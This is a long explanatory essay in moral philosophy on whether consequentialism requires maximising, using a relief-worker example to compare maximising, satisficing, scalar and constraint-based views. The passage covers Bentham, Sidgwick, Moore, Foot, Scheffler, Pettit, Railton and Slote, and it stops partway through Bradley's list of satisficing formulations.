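# Does consequentialism require maximising? Ranking outcomes and acting to bring about the best one

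## Ranking outcomes, judging acts and choosing what to aim at

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories according to which an act's moral standing depends only on how good its outcome is. The best known is classic utilitarianism, the view of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. They held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, and that the right act is the one that brings about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone's equally. Few philosophers now accept all of this, but many more accept, or are at least drawn to, the idea that one should do what has the best consequences, which doesn't depend on the claims about pleasure.

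That phrase combines three separate ideas. It presupposes a ranking of the outcomes open to the agent. It treats that ranking as a standard for judging whether acts are right or wrong. It also sounds like advice about what the agent should aim at when deciding. Someone can accept the ranking but reject the standard, or accept both and still reject the aim. Much of the argument over whether consequentialists have to be maximisers depends on which of the three is in dispute.

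Suppose a relief worker has supplies for a village and four ways to spend the next day. She can seize a stranger's lorry by force and get everything through quickly. She can drive all night in her own van, doing herself serious harm. She can make the ordinary delivery, or she can stay at home. The net values of the four outcomes are 100, 90, 60 and 0, after subtracting all harms, including the stranger's fear and loss in the first and the harm to the worker in the second.

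Suppose too that she knows all this for certain. Real agents don't, so most consequentialists talk about expected value, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) mentions this complication but sets it aside because the simpler version already displays the features in dispute. The example of the lorry and the van leaves it out for the same reason.

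### The ranking

Scheffler describes the usual consequentialist theory as built in two steps. The theorist first gives a principle for ranking overall states of affairs from best to worst, then adds that each agent must always produce the highest-ranked state they can. Someone who has taken only the first step can tell the relief worker that seizing the lorry has a better outcome than driving all night, but not what she must do.

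Philosophers distinguish evaluative verdicts, such as "good" and "better", from deontic ones, such as "required", "permitted", "forbidden" and "wrong". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, evaluative verdicts bear directly on what one should prefer, while deontic verdicts also bear directly on what one should do and whom one should praise or blame. So it seems a villager could reasonably prefer the outcome in which the worker takes the lorry and still think it wrong of her to take it. Some philosophers deny that the two kinds of verdict can differ in this way, but they need to argue for that view.

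An act's outcome, in the wide sense used here, is everything that will be the case if the agent does it, including the act itself. Scheffler says explicitly that the consequentialist does not separate an act from its after-effects and rank only the after-effects. So the outcome of seizing the lorry includes the seizure, and anyone who thinks that violence is bad in itself, apart from the fear and injury it causes, can subtract something for it. The example's figure of 100 is what remains after that subtraction, so nobody can reject the seizure simply by complaining that the ranking leaves out the violence.

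Consequentialists can disagree about how to rank outcomes while agreeing that we must bring about the best one. David Cummiskey gives a simple case in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). In one scenario, person A's life rates 10 out of 10 and person B's rates 2. In the other, both rate 5. A classical utilitarian adds up the ratings, gets 12 for the first scenario and 10 for the second, and ranks the first higher. A consequentialist who thinks it matters how well-being is spread between people may rank the second higher.

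Both of Cummiskey's rankings are agent-neutral, meaning they are the same for everyone. An agent-relative ranking may vary with the agent. The relief worker might put the outcome containing her own act of violence at the bottom, while a bystander puts it at the top. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) class simple consequentialism as agent-neutral and deontology, the main rival family of theories, as agent-relative. The four numbers in the example are agent-neutral, so the worker, the villagers and the lorry's owner all have reason to agree on them.

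### The standard

A standard is an account of what makes an act right. According to the maximising standard, as Portmore states it in *Consequentialism*, an act is permissible if and only if, and ultimately because, no available alternative has an outcome that ranks higher.

If two acts tie for best, a maximiser may do either, because no alternative outranks either of them. If the right act had to beat every alternative, neither of the tied acts would be right, which is an odd result. So a maximiser need not believe that there is always exactly one right thing to do.

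The second is the phrase "and ultimately because". Portmore imagines a believer who thinks that an act is permissible just when God does not forbid it, and that God forbids exactly those acts that fail to maximise the good. The believer and the maximising consequentialist agree about whether any given act is permissible. But they hold different theories, since the believer thinks that an act is wrong because God forbids it, and that its failure to maximise the good explains only why God forbids it. Maximising consequentialism is therefore a claim about what makes acts right, so someone can agree with it about which acts are right without being a consequentialist.

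A consequentialist can also keep the ranking and use it differently. On Portmore's broad definition, a consequentialist ranks outcomes and then makes the normative status of acts some increasing function of how their outcomes rank. Roughly, moving an act's outcome up the ranking can improve the act's status but can't worsen it. One such function makes only acts with the top-ranked outcome permissible, and another makes any act permissible if its outcome ranks above a certain level. Some consequentialists don't classify acts as right or wrong at all, and hold that acts are simply better or worse than one another.

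### The aim

According to the classic utilitarians, the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome does not imply that people should look for the best outcome when deciding what to do. Bentham wrote that nobody should expect his calculation of pleasures and pains to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". Sidgwick observed that we need not always consciously aim at the end that supplies the criterion of rightness.

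Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, explicitly distinguished an account of right-making characteristics from a decision-making procedure. He used the distinction to answer objections that nobody can apply utilitarianism, or that trying to apply it leads to paradox. He argued that these objections fail because they mistake an account of what makes acts right for a method of choosing them.

Similar gaps are common outside ethics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong points out that the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight, but golfers don't calculate the forces when lining up a shot. He adds that the criterion of a good investment is its total return, while the best way for most people to choose investments may be simply to buy an index fund. Cummiskey's example is a tennis player, who plays best when absorbed in the game. A maximiser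 can likewise advise the relief worker to follow a sensible routine if working out the value of every route would waste time or cause mistakes.

A person's aim can also be more demanding than her standard for acting rightly. The worker might drive all night because she wants to do as much good as she can without robbing anyone, yet think that neither she nor a colleague would have done wrong by making the ordinary delivery. Many generous people seem to think this way, so what someone strives for is a poor guide to what they believe morality requires.

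### From "only consequences count" to "only the best will do"

Separating ranking, judging and choosing reveals a step that many definitions of consequentialism take without comment. Michael Slote drew attention to it in the 1984 paper *Satisficing Consequentialism*, which did much to start the modern debate about whether consequentialists must maximise. Slote distinguished the thesis that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are from the thesis that an act is right only if its consequences are the best available. The second thesis, understood as the complete test of rightness, entails the first, but the first does not entail the second.

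We can prove both halves using only the relief worker's numbers. According to the first thesis, the values of the available outcomes determine which acts are right. Given the values 100, 90, 60 and 0, no further fact about the four options can change which of them are right. Suppose the rule is "an act is right if and only if no available act has a higher number". Anyone who knows the numbers can work out every verdict from this rule, so anyone who accepts it also accepts the first thesis.

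On another rule, an act is right if and only if its number is at least 50. Here too, the numbers determine every verdict, so the acts with 100, 90 and 60 are right and the act with 0 is not. The first thesis is therefore true on this rule, but the second is false, because the ordinary delivery is right without being the best. This one example is enough to show that the second thesis does not follow from the first. The figure of 50 is arbitrary, and where a serious defender of this kind of view would set the threshold is a separate problem.

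The argument is purely logical and shows only that the 50 rule is consistent. The rule "an act is right if and only if its outcome is the worst available" also makes rightness depend only on how good the consequences are, and nobody believes that rule. Portmore's requirement of an increasing function excludes this perverse rule but allows the 50 rule. Slote's separation does show that maximisers need a further argument, because agreeing that only the goodness of outcomes matters does not by itself establish that only the best will do.

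Similarly, Sinnott-Armstrong divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims about the moral rightness of acts. He notes that most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. The table regroups them, with the five about how acts are judged first, followed by the six about how outcomes are ranked.

| Claim | What the classic utilitarian holds | What one could hold instead |
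|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Rightness depends only on consequences | The nature of the act, or the past, matters too |
| Actual | The consequences that count are the actual ones | Foreseen, foreseeable or likely ones count |
| Direct | They are the consequences of the act itself | They are those of a motive, or of a general rule |
| Evaluative | Only the value of the consequences matters | Some non-evaluative feature of them matters |
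| Maximising | Only which consequences are best matters | Satisfactory ones, or an improvement, will do |
| Hedonism | Only pleasure and pain have value | Freedom, knowledge or life has value as well |
| Aggregative | The value of the parts determines which whole is best | One ranks whole worlds directly |
| Total | The total net good matters | The average per person matters |
| Universal | All people or sentient beings count | Only some group counts, or only the agent |
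| Equal consideration | Similar benefits matter equally, whoever gets them | Benefits to the worse off matter more |
| Agent-neutrality | The ranking is the same from every perspective | It may differ from the agent's perspective |

Maximising is thus one of eleven claims, and a hedonist who adds up everyone's pleasure impartially can reject it. G. E. Moore accepted it but rejected hedonism, counting beauty and knowledge as goods alongside pleasure. None of the eleven claims concerns what the agent should have in mind when she decides, which fits with what Bentham and Sidgwick wrote about aims.

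Sinnott-Armstrong has to say "most pairs" rather than "all pairs" because three of the claims form a chain. If rightness depends only on which consequences are best, then it depends only on the value of consequences, and if it depends only on their value, then it depends only on consequences. Neither implication holds in reverse. Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of a theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. On that theory, rightness depends only on consequences but not on how good they are. Under the 50 rule, rightness depends only on the value of consequences, but not only on which are best. Slote's two theses are roughly the evaluative claim and the maximising claim.

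### Four answers to the relief worker

Portmore divides the traditional maximising theory into three parts: it is never permissible to do less than the best, it is always permissible to do the best, and permissible acts are permissible ultimately because they maximise the good. The first two parts make it easy to state what the theory's critics want.

A constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of act even when doing it would have the best outcome, so people who believe in constraints deny that one may always do what is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar constraints hold even where breaking one would reduce the total number of breaches. For example, the worker may not seize one lorry to stop other people from seizing several. An option is a permission to do less than the best, for instance to avoid a heavy personal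 sacrifice, so people who believe in options deny that one must always do what is best. The two are separable, and Scheffler, who calls them agent-centred restrictions and agent-centred prerogatives, constructs a theory with options but no constraints, on which one may always do what is best but need not.

Options allow for supererogatory acts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes as morally good although not strictly required. Driving all night is the obvious candidate.

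The four main answers to the relief worker are then these.

- A maximiser holds that seizing the lorry is the only right act, and that the other three are wrong.
- A satisficer, for whom a good enough outcome makes an act right, holds that the ordinary delivery is right if 60 is good enough, and that the two acts with better outcomes are right as well.
- A scalar consequentialist holds that seizing the lorry is better than driving all night, which is better than the delivery, which is better than staying at home, and draws no line between right and wrong at the fundamental level.
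- A believer in constraints holds that seizing the lorry is wrong, even though its outcome is the best of the four.

The last answer leaves open what she should do instead. Someone who accepts the constraint and rejects options will say she must make the night drive, since 90 is the best outcome the constraint allows. Deontologists typically accept options as well, so they can say she does nothing wrong by making the ordinary delivery, and still admire her if she makes the night drive.

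## The view that only the best available outcome will do

A maximising consequentialist holds that the relief worker acts wrongly if she makes the ordinary delivery, even though the village gets its supplies, because the delivery is worth 60 and she could have brought about 100. People usually trace this view to the classic utilitarians. Henry Sidgwick held it, but the evidence about Jeremy Bentham is mixed, and John Stuart Mill may not have held it.

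### From Hutcheson to Moore

Philosophers wrote about the "greatest happiness" before any of them clearly required people to produce it. In 1725 the Scots-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson wrote that the best action is the one that procures "the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*, this seems to be the phrase's first appearance in English, and Hutcheson never explicitly linked it to an account of our duties. He identified the highest-ranked action but left open whether someone who does the second-best action has done anything wrong.

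Bentham went further in 1776, calling it a "fundamental axiom" that the greatest happiness of the greatest number is the test of right and wrong conduct. The phrase then almost vanished from his published work for over forty years. Burns traces its history in *Happiness and Utility* and notes that it does not appear in the treatise Bentham had largely finished by 1780 and published in 1789.

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham relied on the principle of utility, by which we approve or disapprove of an action according to its tendency to "augment or diminish" the happiness of those concerned. An action conforms to utility when its tendency to increase the community's happiness is greater than its tendency to reduce it. Because this definition contains no superlative, Slote reads Bentham's main text as requiring only that an act increase happiness on balance.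 Seizing the lorry, driving all night and making the ordinary delivery all pass that test, but staying at home does not.

Bentham's wording a little later in the chapter fits this reading. He says that we may call an act that conforms to utility "a right action" or, more cautiously, "not a wrong action". The cautious phrase is useful if several alternative acts can conform to utility. The worker can't be obliged to do three incompatible things tomorrow, but quite possibly none of the three would be wrong. A maximiser can answer that Bentham was only allowing for acts that tie for best.

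Bentham did not specify what we should compare an act with when we ask whether it increases happiness. The delivery adds 60 compared with staying at home, but it leaves people 40 worse off than seizing the lorry would. If we count that 40 as a loss that the delivery causes, then only the best act, or an act tied for best, avoids reducing happiness. The same definition is then a maximising one, although it does not contain the word "best".

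In a note dated July 1822, added to the chapter in the second edition of 1823, Bentham gave the principle a new name, the greatest happiness principle. He described the greatest happiness of everyone whose interest is in question as the only right and proper end of human action, so the superlative is part of the principle here. He chose the new name, he said, because the word "utility" does not clearly suggest pleasure and pain, or draw attention to the number of people affected. He gave no sign that he was now demanding more than before. If he had believed in 1780 that any increase in happiness was enough, the move from "more" to "most" would have been a much bigger change than the one he explained.

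The original text has other evidence on both sides. Burns quotes a passage from its last chapter that defines ethics as the art of directing people's actions towards "the greatest possible quantity of happiness", which counts against Slote. But Bentham also wrote there that each individual ought to perform every act that promises to benefit the community on the whole. Taken literally, this obliges the relief worker to seize the lorry, drive all night and make the ordinary delivery, all on the same day, so Bentham evidently wasn't choosing his words with our question in mind. Sverdlik (2023), in *Bentham's Chapter I*, concludes that the 1780 text seems not to require maximising, but that two formulations added in 1823 do. Sverdlik also concludes that, on balance, Bentham already thought in 1780 that the principle required it. That is probably right, though Slote has a fair point that the definition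 in the first chapter doesn't commit Bentham to maximising.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bentham also introduced the word "maximising" into English, but Mill, his most famous successor, explicitly rejected the requirement to maximise utility. Mill's best-known formula is that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". That makes rightness sound like a matter of degree, so it is harder to read Mill as drawing a sharp line between the best act and all the others.

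In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick defined utilitarianism as the theory that the objectively right conduct, in any circumstances, is whatever will produce the most happiness on the whole, taking into account everyone affected. He added that a utilitarian must hold that it is "always wrong" to knowingly act against what one believes would most promote the happiness of all. The definition concerns an act's results, while the addition concerns the agent's beliefs about them. The relief worker who makes the delivery acts wrongly by both standards, because she is certain of the numbers and they are correct.

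In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore tried to make the requirement to maximise true by definition. He held that to call an act our duty is to say that it will cause more good to exist than any possible alternative. If so, people who think we may sometimes do less than the best are misusing the word "duty". By the time of *Ethics* (1912), Moore had abandoned the definition because it would make the claim that we ought to do what has the best consequences a tautology, which it plainly isn't. He relied instead on a claim he found self-evident, that it must always be wrong to knowingly make the world worse on the whole than it would have been if one had acted differently.

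### Preferring the better

Moore's claim attracts even some philosophers who reject consequentialism. Philippa Foot, one of its leading critics, thought that the theory has a "spellbinding force" which comes from a simple thought, that it is never right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out an argument adapted from a 1985 paper in which Foot discussed this thought. In slightly different words, it runs like this:

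1. Taken all together, an act's consequences have no further consequences. (Premise)
2. So nothing else is at stake when we choose between complete sets of consequences. (From 1)
3. When nothing else is at stake, choosing something worse over something better can never be right. (Premise)
4. So choosing a worse complete set of consequences over a better one can never be right. (From 2 and 3)
5. To choose an act is to choose its complete set of consequences. (Premise)
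6. So we ought always to choose an act whose consequences are at least as good as those of every alternative. (From 4 and 5)

The opening premise removes the usual justification for choosing something worse. People sensibly choose unpleasant medicine over pleasant cordial, or a smaller flat over a larger one, for the sake of something further, such as their health or a shorter journey to work. But there is nothing further once everything is included. Suppose the relief worker explains that she didn't drive all night because it would have harmed her. The figure of 90 already takes that harm into account. If she says instead that she wanted to be fit for work the next day, the good she will do then belongs in the figures too. Any reason she gives is either already included in the figures or shows that we should correct them.

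A maximiser can count rest, friendship and personal plans as goods, which answers the complaint that she ignores them and is probably the strongest part of her case. She insists only that, having counted them, we shouldn't appeal to them again to justify choosing an outcome with a lower total.

Statement 2 may still not follow from premise 1, because something can matter to us for what it indicates as well as for what it causes. The *Consequentialism* article gives the example of a driver looking at a speedometer. The needle doesn't affect the car's speed, but the driver cares about its position because it shows how fast the car is going. Similarly, an act may show what kind of person someone already is without making her that kind of person.

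The maximiser has a decent reply. If the worker is already callous or already kind, she will have been so whichever option she takes. Her choice may reveal this, and revealing it may have effects, but her choice doesn't determine whether it is true. Someone who believes in constraints has a more direct objection to statement 2. When the worker considers seizing the lorry, she also faces the question of whether she may do such a thing at all, and it's not obvious that this is a question about consequences.

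Premise 5 has a different problem, which is that nobody knows most of the consequences of what they do, so it seems odd to say that they choose them. A natural repair is to replace the complete set of consequences with the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and to rank these by expected value. But people often act without having formed any expectation about the overall results, as the *Consequentialism* article points out. A maximiser could reply that an act settles which consequences come about, whether or not the agent thinks about them. Premise 3 then loses some of its appeal, though, because choosing the worse seems obviously wrong when it is done knowingly, a word that Moore's version also includes. The argument is most persuasive about cases like the relief worker's, where the agent knows what she is passing up. It gives much weaker support to the view that an act is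 wrong whenever its actual outcome turns out not to be the best.

The argument against anyone who thinks that a good enough outcome will do depends mainly on premise 3. Such a person accepts that 90 is better than 60, and that the figures include everything, but still thinks the delivery is permissible. The maximiser finds this incredible. But Foot's simple thought was about *preferring* the worse outcome, while premise 3 is about *choosing* it, and a person can choose the worse outcome without preferring it. If the worker hoped that the village would end up with the worse outcome, we would think something was badly wrong with her. It's much less obvious that she does wrong if she hopes for the better outcome, sees that it would take a night of misery to bring it about, and makes the delivery instead. So the maximiser needs a further reason to think that someone who ranks one outcome above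 another must also choose it. Foot herself objected to an earlier step, since she doubted that "better state of affairs" has the meaning that the argument needs.

### Maximising as a principle of rationality

The further reason usually comes from a general view about rational choice, which Scheffler calls maximising rationality in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985). On this view, if someone accepts that achieving a goal is desirable, and one of her two options is certain to achieve it better than the other, then, other things being equal, it is rational for her to choose the better one.

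The principle is hard to dispute in ordinary cases. Someone who wants to get home quickly, and knows which of two otherwise similar roads is faster, has no reason to take the other. Consequentialism seems to apply the same reasoning to morality, since it begins with an account of what is desirable overall and requires us to promote as much of it as we can. According to Scheffler, this is why the theory troubles people who don't accept it, because they already reason this way when they plan a journey or spend money. It is also why he finds constraints puzzling, as they may forbid an act even when it would lead to fewer acts of the kind they forbid.

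But maximising rationality is a principle about how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. Egoism, the view that each person ought always to pursue her own greatest advantage, satisfies it as well as consequentialism does. If the relief worker cares only about her own comfort, she should probably stay at home, which has a value of 0 in the impartial ranking but may come first in hers. She is then rational by Scheffler's principle. As he describes it, ordinary morality faces opposition from people who think we should always pursue our own good and from people who think we should always pursue everyone's, and both can accuse it of irrationality on the same grounds.

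A maximising consequentialist therefore can't derive her theory from maximising rationality alone. She also needs the substantive moral claim that the overall good, impartially assessed, is the goal that matters for judging acts. The egoist rejects this claim. People who accept the ranking of outcomes and ask only whether they must act on it have not thereby accepted the claim either. They accept that one outcome would be a better thing to happen than another. That doesn't obviously commit them to making the promotion of better outcomes their only goal, or the only basis for judging what they do.

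Scheffler's phrase "other things being equal" allows for this. He notes that it can be rational to do worse by one goal to do better by another. If the relief worker has two goals, helping the village and looking after her health, she can trade one off against the other. The maximiser will say that the overall good already includes her health at its proper weight, so the figures of 90 and 60 already reflect the trade-off. The worker may reply that this weight is proper from an impartial point of view, whereas she is deciding from her own. The principle does not settle which of them is right.

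The principle also can't decide between two acts that would both fully meet a goal. Suppose the worker's goal is for the village to have enough food until Friday, and either the night drive or the ordinary delivery would certainly achieve this. Neither achieves it better, so maximising rationality doesn't favour either. To use the principle against her, the maximiser has to argue that she ought to have a goal that goes beyond "enough". Scheffler thinks the principle is powerful and central to how we reason, but adds that it may not be the whole of rationality.

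### Keeping the standard and dropping the aim

Even people who accept these arguments may not want to live by them. Someone who stops to calculate before deciding whether to tell the truth isn't really honest, and a parent who spends an hour with a child because it is the most valuable use of the time seems to lack something parents should have. Bentham and Sidgwick had the outline of a reply, since neither thought people must consciously aim at the general happiness in everything they do. Philip Pettit and Peter Railton later worked out in detail how a maximiser can judge acts by whether they are best and still often advise people not to look for the best one.

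In his 1984 companion to Slote's paper, Pettit pointed out that the maximiser's formula, "one ought to choose the best option", has two readings, depending on the scope of "ought". On the wide-scope reading, "ought" covers the whole phrase "choose the best option", so the agent's task is to find and choose whatever is best. On the narrow-scope reading, "ought" attaches only to the option, so she ought to choose whichever option is in fact best, however she thinks of it. Suppose the coast road is the best route to the village and a worker takes it out of habit. On the narrow reading she has done what she ought, although she never asked which route was best. A maximiser who adopts this reading has a standard for judging options but has not yet said how people should deliberate.

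Pettit then gave two reasons why such a maximiser might adopt a policy of accepting an option that is good enough. One is that trying to justify every step by calculation leads to a regress. Comparing routes takes time, so the worker has to calculate whether one more comparison would be worth the time. That calculation also takes time, so she has to calculate whether it is worth doing, and so on, and she never sets out. She has to stop somewhere without having worked out that it is the best place to stop, and taking the first satisfactory route is one way to do so.

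The regress shows that some stopping rule is necessary, but not that the rule must be "take the first that is good enough". She might instead compare exactly three routes and take the best, or ask a colleague. Which rule works best depends on the circumstances. Railton describes the same regress and concludes more generally that we need settled habits of giving more or less time to a decision, depending on how important it seems, how much we know and how predictable the results are.

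Pettit's other reason is that moderation can be a by-product, something one can't get by aiming at it. Being content with a modest amount may make life better for a person and those around her. But if she checks on each occasion whether being content would produce the most good, she is still looking for the best, so she isn't content and doesn't get these benefits. To get them, she has to adopt a policy of accepting enough and follow it. She adopts the policy because it leads to better results, but she doesn't have those results in mind when she follows it. Pettit defended such policies only where they bring some gain, and he thought it irrational to take a worse option for no reason.

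Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes John, a model husband who is always attentive to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. He adds that he is fond of her, so helping her is no great burden. His reasoning isn't selfish, and a consequentialist could hardly fault it. Yet Anne might reasonably feel hurt. She may have hoped that he looked after her for her own sake, but he seems to regard even his affection from a distance, as one more fact that makes him an efficient source of help.

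Juan, another model husband, answers the same kind of question differently. He says he loves Linda and even likes her, so it means a lot to him to do things for her. His friend, who knows he is a man of principle, asks about the needier people he could be helping instead. Juan replies that he thinks the world is better when people can have relationships like his and Linda's, that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest, and that people who try to save the world alone tend to burn out. He can therefore defend his marriage morally much as John does, but that defence is not his reason for looking after Linda.

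Railton uses the contrast to separate two views that people easily confuse. *Subjective consequentialism* is the view that whenever someone faces a choice, she should try to work out which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. *Objective consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if, of the acts available to the agent, it would in fact most promote the good. The objective view sets a standard for acts without prescribing how to think, so it favours whatever way of thinking leads people to meet that standard. A *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to leading the life that objective consequentialism recommends, but not to any particular method of making decisions.

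Railton has to explain how this commitment can be real if it's absent from most of a person's thoughts. He answers with a counterfactual condition. Juan doesn't usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. On a professional's advice, the player learns to care about the play itself, and he begins to win more. He now plays largely for the love of it, but he would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse, and he has no need to hide this from himself. His love of the play is genuine even though he cultivated it in order to win.

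The sophisticated consequentialist often has reason not to calculate. Some emergencies leave no time for it. A timid employee may know that if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise, he'll lose his nerve. A tightrope walker had better not reflect on the value of concentrating. Railton includes John among these examples because John's constant readiness to look at his marriage from the standpoint of overall good destroys something John himself would recognise as good.

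Good habits don't guarantee the best act every time. Suppose a rescuer will face ten emergencies. If she always acts at once, nine outcomes have a value of 10 each, and in the tenth she makes a hasty mistake with a value of −5, for a total of 85. If she always stops to think, each outcome has a value of 6, for a total of 60. She should become someone who acts at once, assuming she can't train herself to hesitate only in the tenth case. But her act in that case had a value of −5, when she could have achieved 6 by stopping to think. Some consequentialists would say the act was right because it came from the best disposition she could have. Railton says the act was wrong, but that she was right to develop the disposition that led to it.

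### A standard that nobody consults

Bernard Williams thought it a sign of grave trouble for consequentialism that people might have to stop using it to make decisions in important areas of life. If things go best when people don't think about what would be best, the standard can seem to have no practical use.

In most realistic cases, people would use the standard more often than the objection implies. The worker needn't consult it on the road, but she or her agency can use it to choose between routines, by asking which gets more help to more villages over a year. Juan consults something like it when his friend presses him. A person can also use it to review a habit and decide to change it. Toby Ord develops this line of thought in *Beyond Action* (2009). He takes up the classical utilitarians' reply that consequentialism requires the decision procedure and motives that lead to the best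 outcome, and doesn't require naive calculation or purely benevolent motives. He argues that we should assess everything by its consequences, including acts, motives and character. On that approach, consequentialists can themselves conclude that calculating often has bad results.

Railton also considers an extreme case, in which an all-knowing demon inflicts terrible punishments on humanity to the extent that people fail to reason as Kantians. Consequentialists would then have reason to convert to Kantianism, and perhaps even to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton denies that this would refute objective consequentialism, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether it would be good for people to accept it. Similarly, overestimating his chances may help a patient recover faster without improving the odds he started with.

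One might hold moral theories in particular to a publicity condition, which Railton associates with John Rawls. Under this condition, people must be able to recognise the true moral theory and teach it openly without violating it. Railton objects that this begs the question, because it exempts the acts of adopting and teaching a theory from assessment by their consequences. To the worry that a theory which fails the condition could lead people to abuse and manipulate one another, he replies that no way of making decisions is immune to this, since a second demon could increase abuse in proportion to how faithfully people followed Kant.

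The reply works against a condition that must hold in every imaginable world. A defender of publicity could demand only that people be able to teach the theory openly in the actual world. Sidgwick took seriously the possibility that utilitarianism fails even this test, and thought it might then be best for an "enlightened few" to know the truth about morality and keep it from everyone else. Many people will find that hard to accept, since it seems strange for a rule to bind people who are better off never hearing of it. Railton grants that it is a difficult question whether any publicity condition is justified, and he doesn't fully discuss it. But his demon example does show that a standard can be true without being a good guide to deliberation, and a maximiser needs only that to separate the two.

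Another objection is that objective consequentialism is too vague to guide anyone if it doesn't prescribe a method of making decisions. Railton answers that its criterion is definite, and that which methods best satisfy it is a difficult empirical question. Insisting on one method whatever its results would contradict the criterion.

### Knowingly doing less than the best

In the cases so far, people missed the best act because they lacked time or information, or because thinking about it would have spoiled it. None of these reasons applies in Railton's hardest case. Juan and Linda are married but work in different places, and they normally see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he decides to make an extra trip to be with her. If he sent the fare to Oxfam instead, it would pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that giving the money would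 have better consequences overall, even after counting Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any damage to the marriage, and that Juan knows this and could stay at home and write the cheque if he tried.

On Railton's view, Juan acts wrongly when he goes to see Linda. But to have written the cheque instead, he would have had to be less devoted to her, and he might then have become cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life. So Juan may ought to have a character that sometimes leads him to do, knowingly, what he ought not to do. Of the characters he could actually have, the one with which he would do the most good over his lifetime is one that leads him to make this trip, even though Railton allows that staying at home this once would not damage his character.

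Railton thinks the case shows that Sidgwick was confused. While discussing the ideal utilitarian character, Sidgwick said that it is always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes best. Railton objects that the agent's belief may be mistaken, so that the act he believes inferior is in fact the right one. He also objects that the ideal character may include a willingness to act against maximal happiness for the sake of deep personal commitments. The first objection seems correct if rightness depends on actual results. The second does not undermine Sidgwick's judgment of the act, because Railton also thinks Juan's trip is wrong. They disagree about whether a person with the best character would ever make such a trip.

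Many people will find it absurd to call the trip wrong. Railton says that by "not right" he means only that it wasn't the best act available, that it may still have merit, and that whether to blame Juan is a separate question. He also suspects that our sympathy responds more to Juan's character than to the act, because we wouldn't much like a husband who could write the cheque. This softens the verdict, but the less it means to call an act wrong, the less the maximiser disagrees with someone who would rank the cheque above the trip without calling the trip wrong.

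The distinction between standard and aim also does little to defend the relief worker. She already knows the four values, so she has no calculation to avoid and no uncertainty to manage. Suppose she makes the ordinary delivery because she isn't the kind of person who robs strangers or wrecks her own health. If that is the most beneficial character she could have, a maximiser can treat her like Juan and say that a good character led her to a wrong act. If she makes the delivery only because she thinks 60 is good enough, a maximiser can't defend her in this way.

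## The view that a good enough outcome makes an act right

Slote meant satisficing consequentialism to allow that a relief worker who makes the ordinary delivery because she thinks 60 is good enough could be right.

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for taking an acceptable option instead of holding out for the best. In *Progressive Consequentialism*, Jamieson and Elliot (2009) point out that Simon wanted to limit the time and effort spent searching, and they doubt that a good rule of thumb for making decisions is also a good account of what justifies an act. A maximiser can use Simon's method without giving up maximising, as Pettit did. Slote makes the much stronger claim that an act that falls short of the best can itself be right.

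### Slote's three helpers

In one of Slote's examples, a family's car breaks down late at night outside a resort hotel. They can't afford a room, so the manager gives them one for free. She goes down the list of vacant rooms and picks the first one that is in good repair and big enough, without searching the rest for the nicest. Slote thinks that, by ordinary moral standards, she does nothing wrong. He says the same of a battlefield medic who treats the first badly wounded soldier he reaches without checking whether someone nearby is worse off, and of a doctor who feels drawn to India and goes to treat the sick there, although he could do more good elsewhere.

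A maximiser can easily explain the medic's choice, since comparing wounds takes time and soldiers may die while he does it. The doctor would have to give up something he cares about to do more good, so anyone who believes in options can defend him without appealing to the idea of "good enough". The hotel is the important case because, as Slote emphasised, the manager could have done better without giving anything up. If she acted rightly, it can't be because doing better would have required a sacrifice.

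But the manager doesn't know that a better room is free, and she saves a minute or two by not looking further. Suppose instead that she has the keys to two rooms, knows that the family would be happier in the one with the view, would lose nothing by giving them either, and hands over the key to the other room. Jamieson and Elliot object to satisficing with a similar case, in which an agent could deliver a benefit of N or of N+1 with the same sacrifice and certainty. They ask how it could be right to choose the smaller benefit with a clear mind. Many people would call the manager's choice odd rather than wrong, perhaps because so little is at stake and she is giving the room away. That reaction gives Slote some support, but people may not react the same way when more than a view is at stake.

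Turri, in *Satisficing*, finds more general support in ordinary beliefs about charity. People ordinarily think that someone who gives five percent of her income to famine relief does nothing wrong, and that giving fifty percent would be better but isn't obligatory, so common sense seems committed to satisficing. However, common sense may excuse the smaller gift because the larger one would be such a sacrifice, not because the smaller one does enough good. A satisficer has to decide which explanation she believes, and most later repairs to the theory depend on the explanation about sacrifice.

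### Where to put the bar

Slote suggested that "good enough" might be some percentage or other function of the best result available. In his 2006 paper *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Ben Bradley set out several precise versions of the theory in order to attack them, and three are especially useful here.

- **Absolute level.** There is a number n such that an act is right if and only if its outcome is worth at least n or is the best available.
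- **Fraction of the distance.** There is a fraction n such that an act is right if and only if its outcome lies at least that fraction of the way from the worst available outcome to the best.
- **Fixed margin.** There is a positive number n such that an act is right if and only if its outcome falls short of the best by no more than n.

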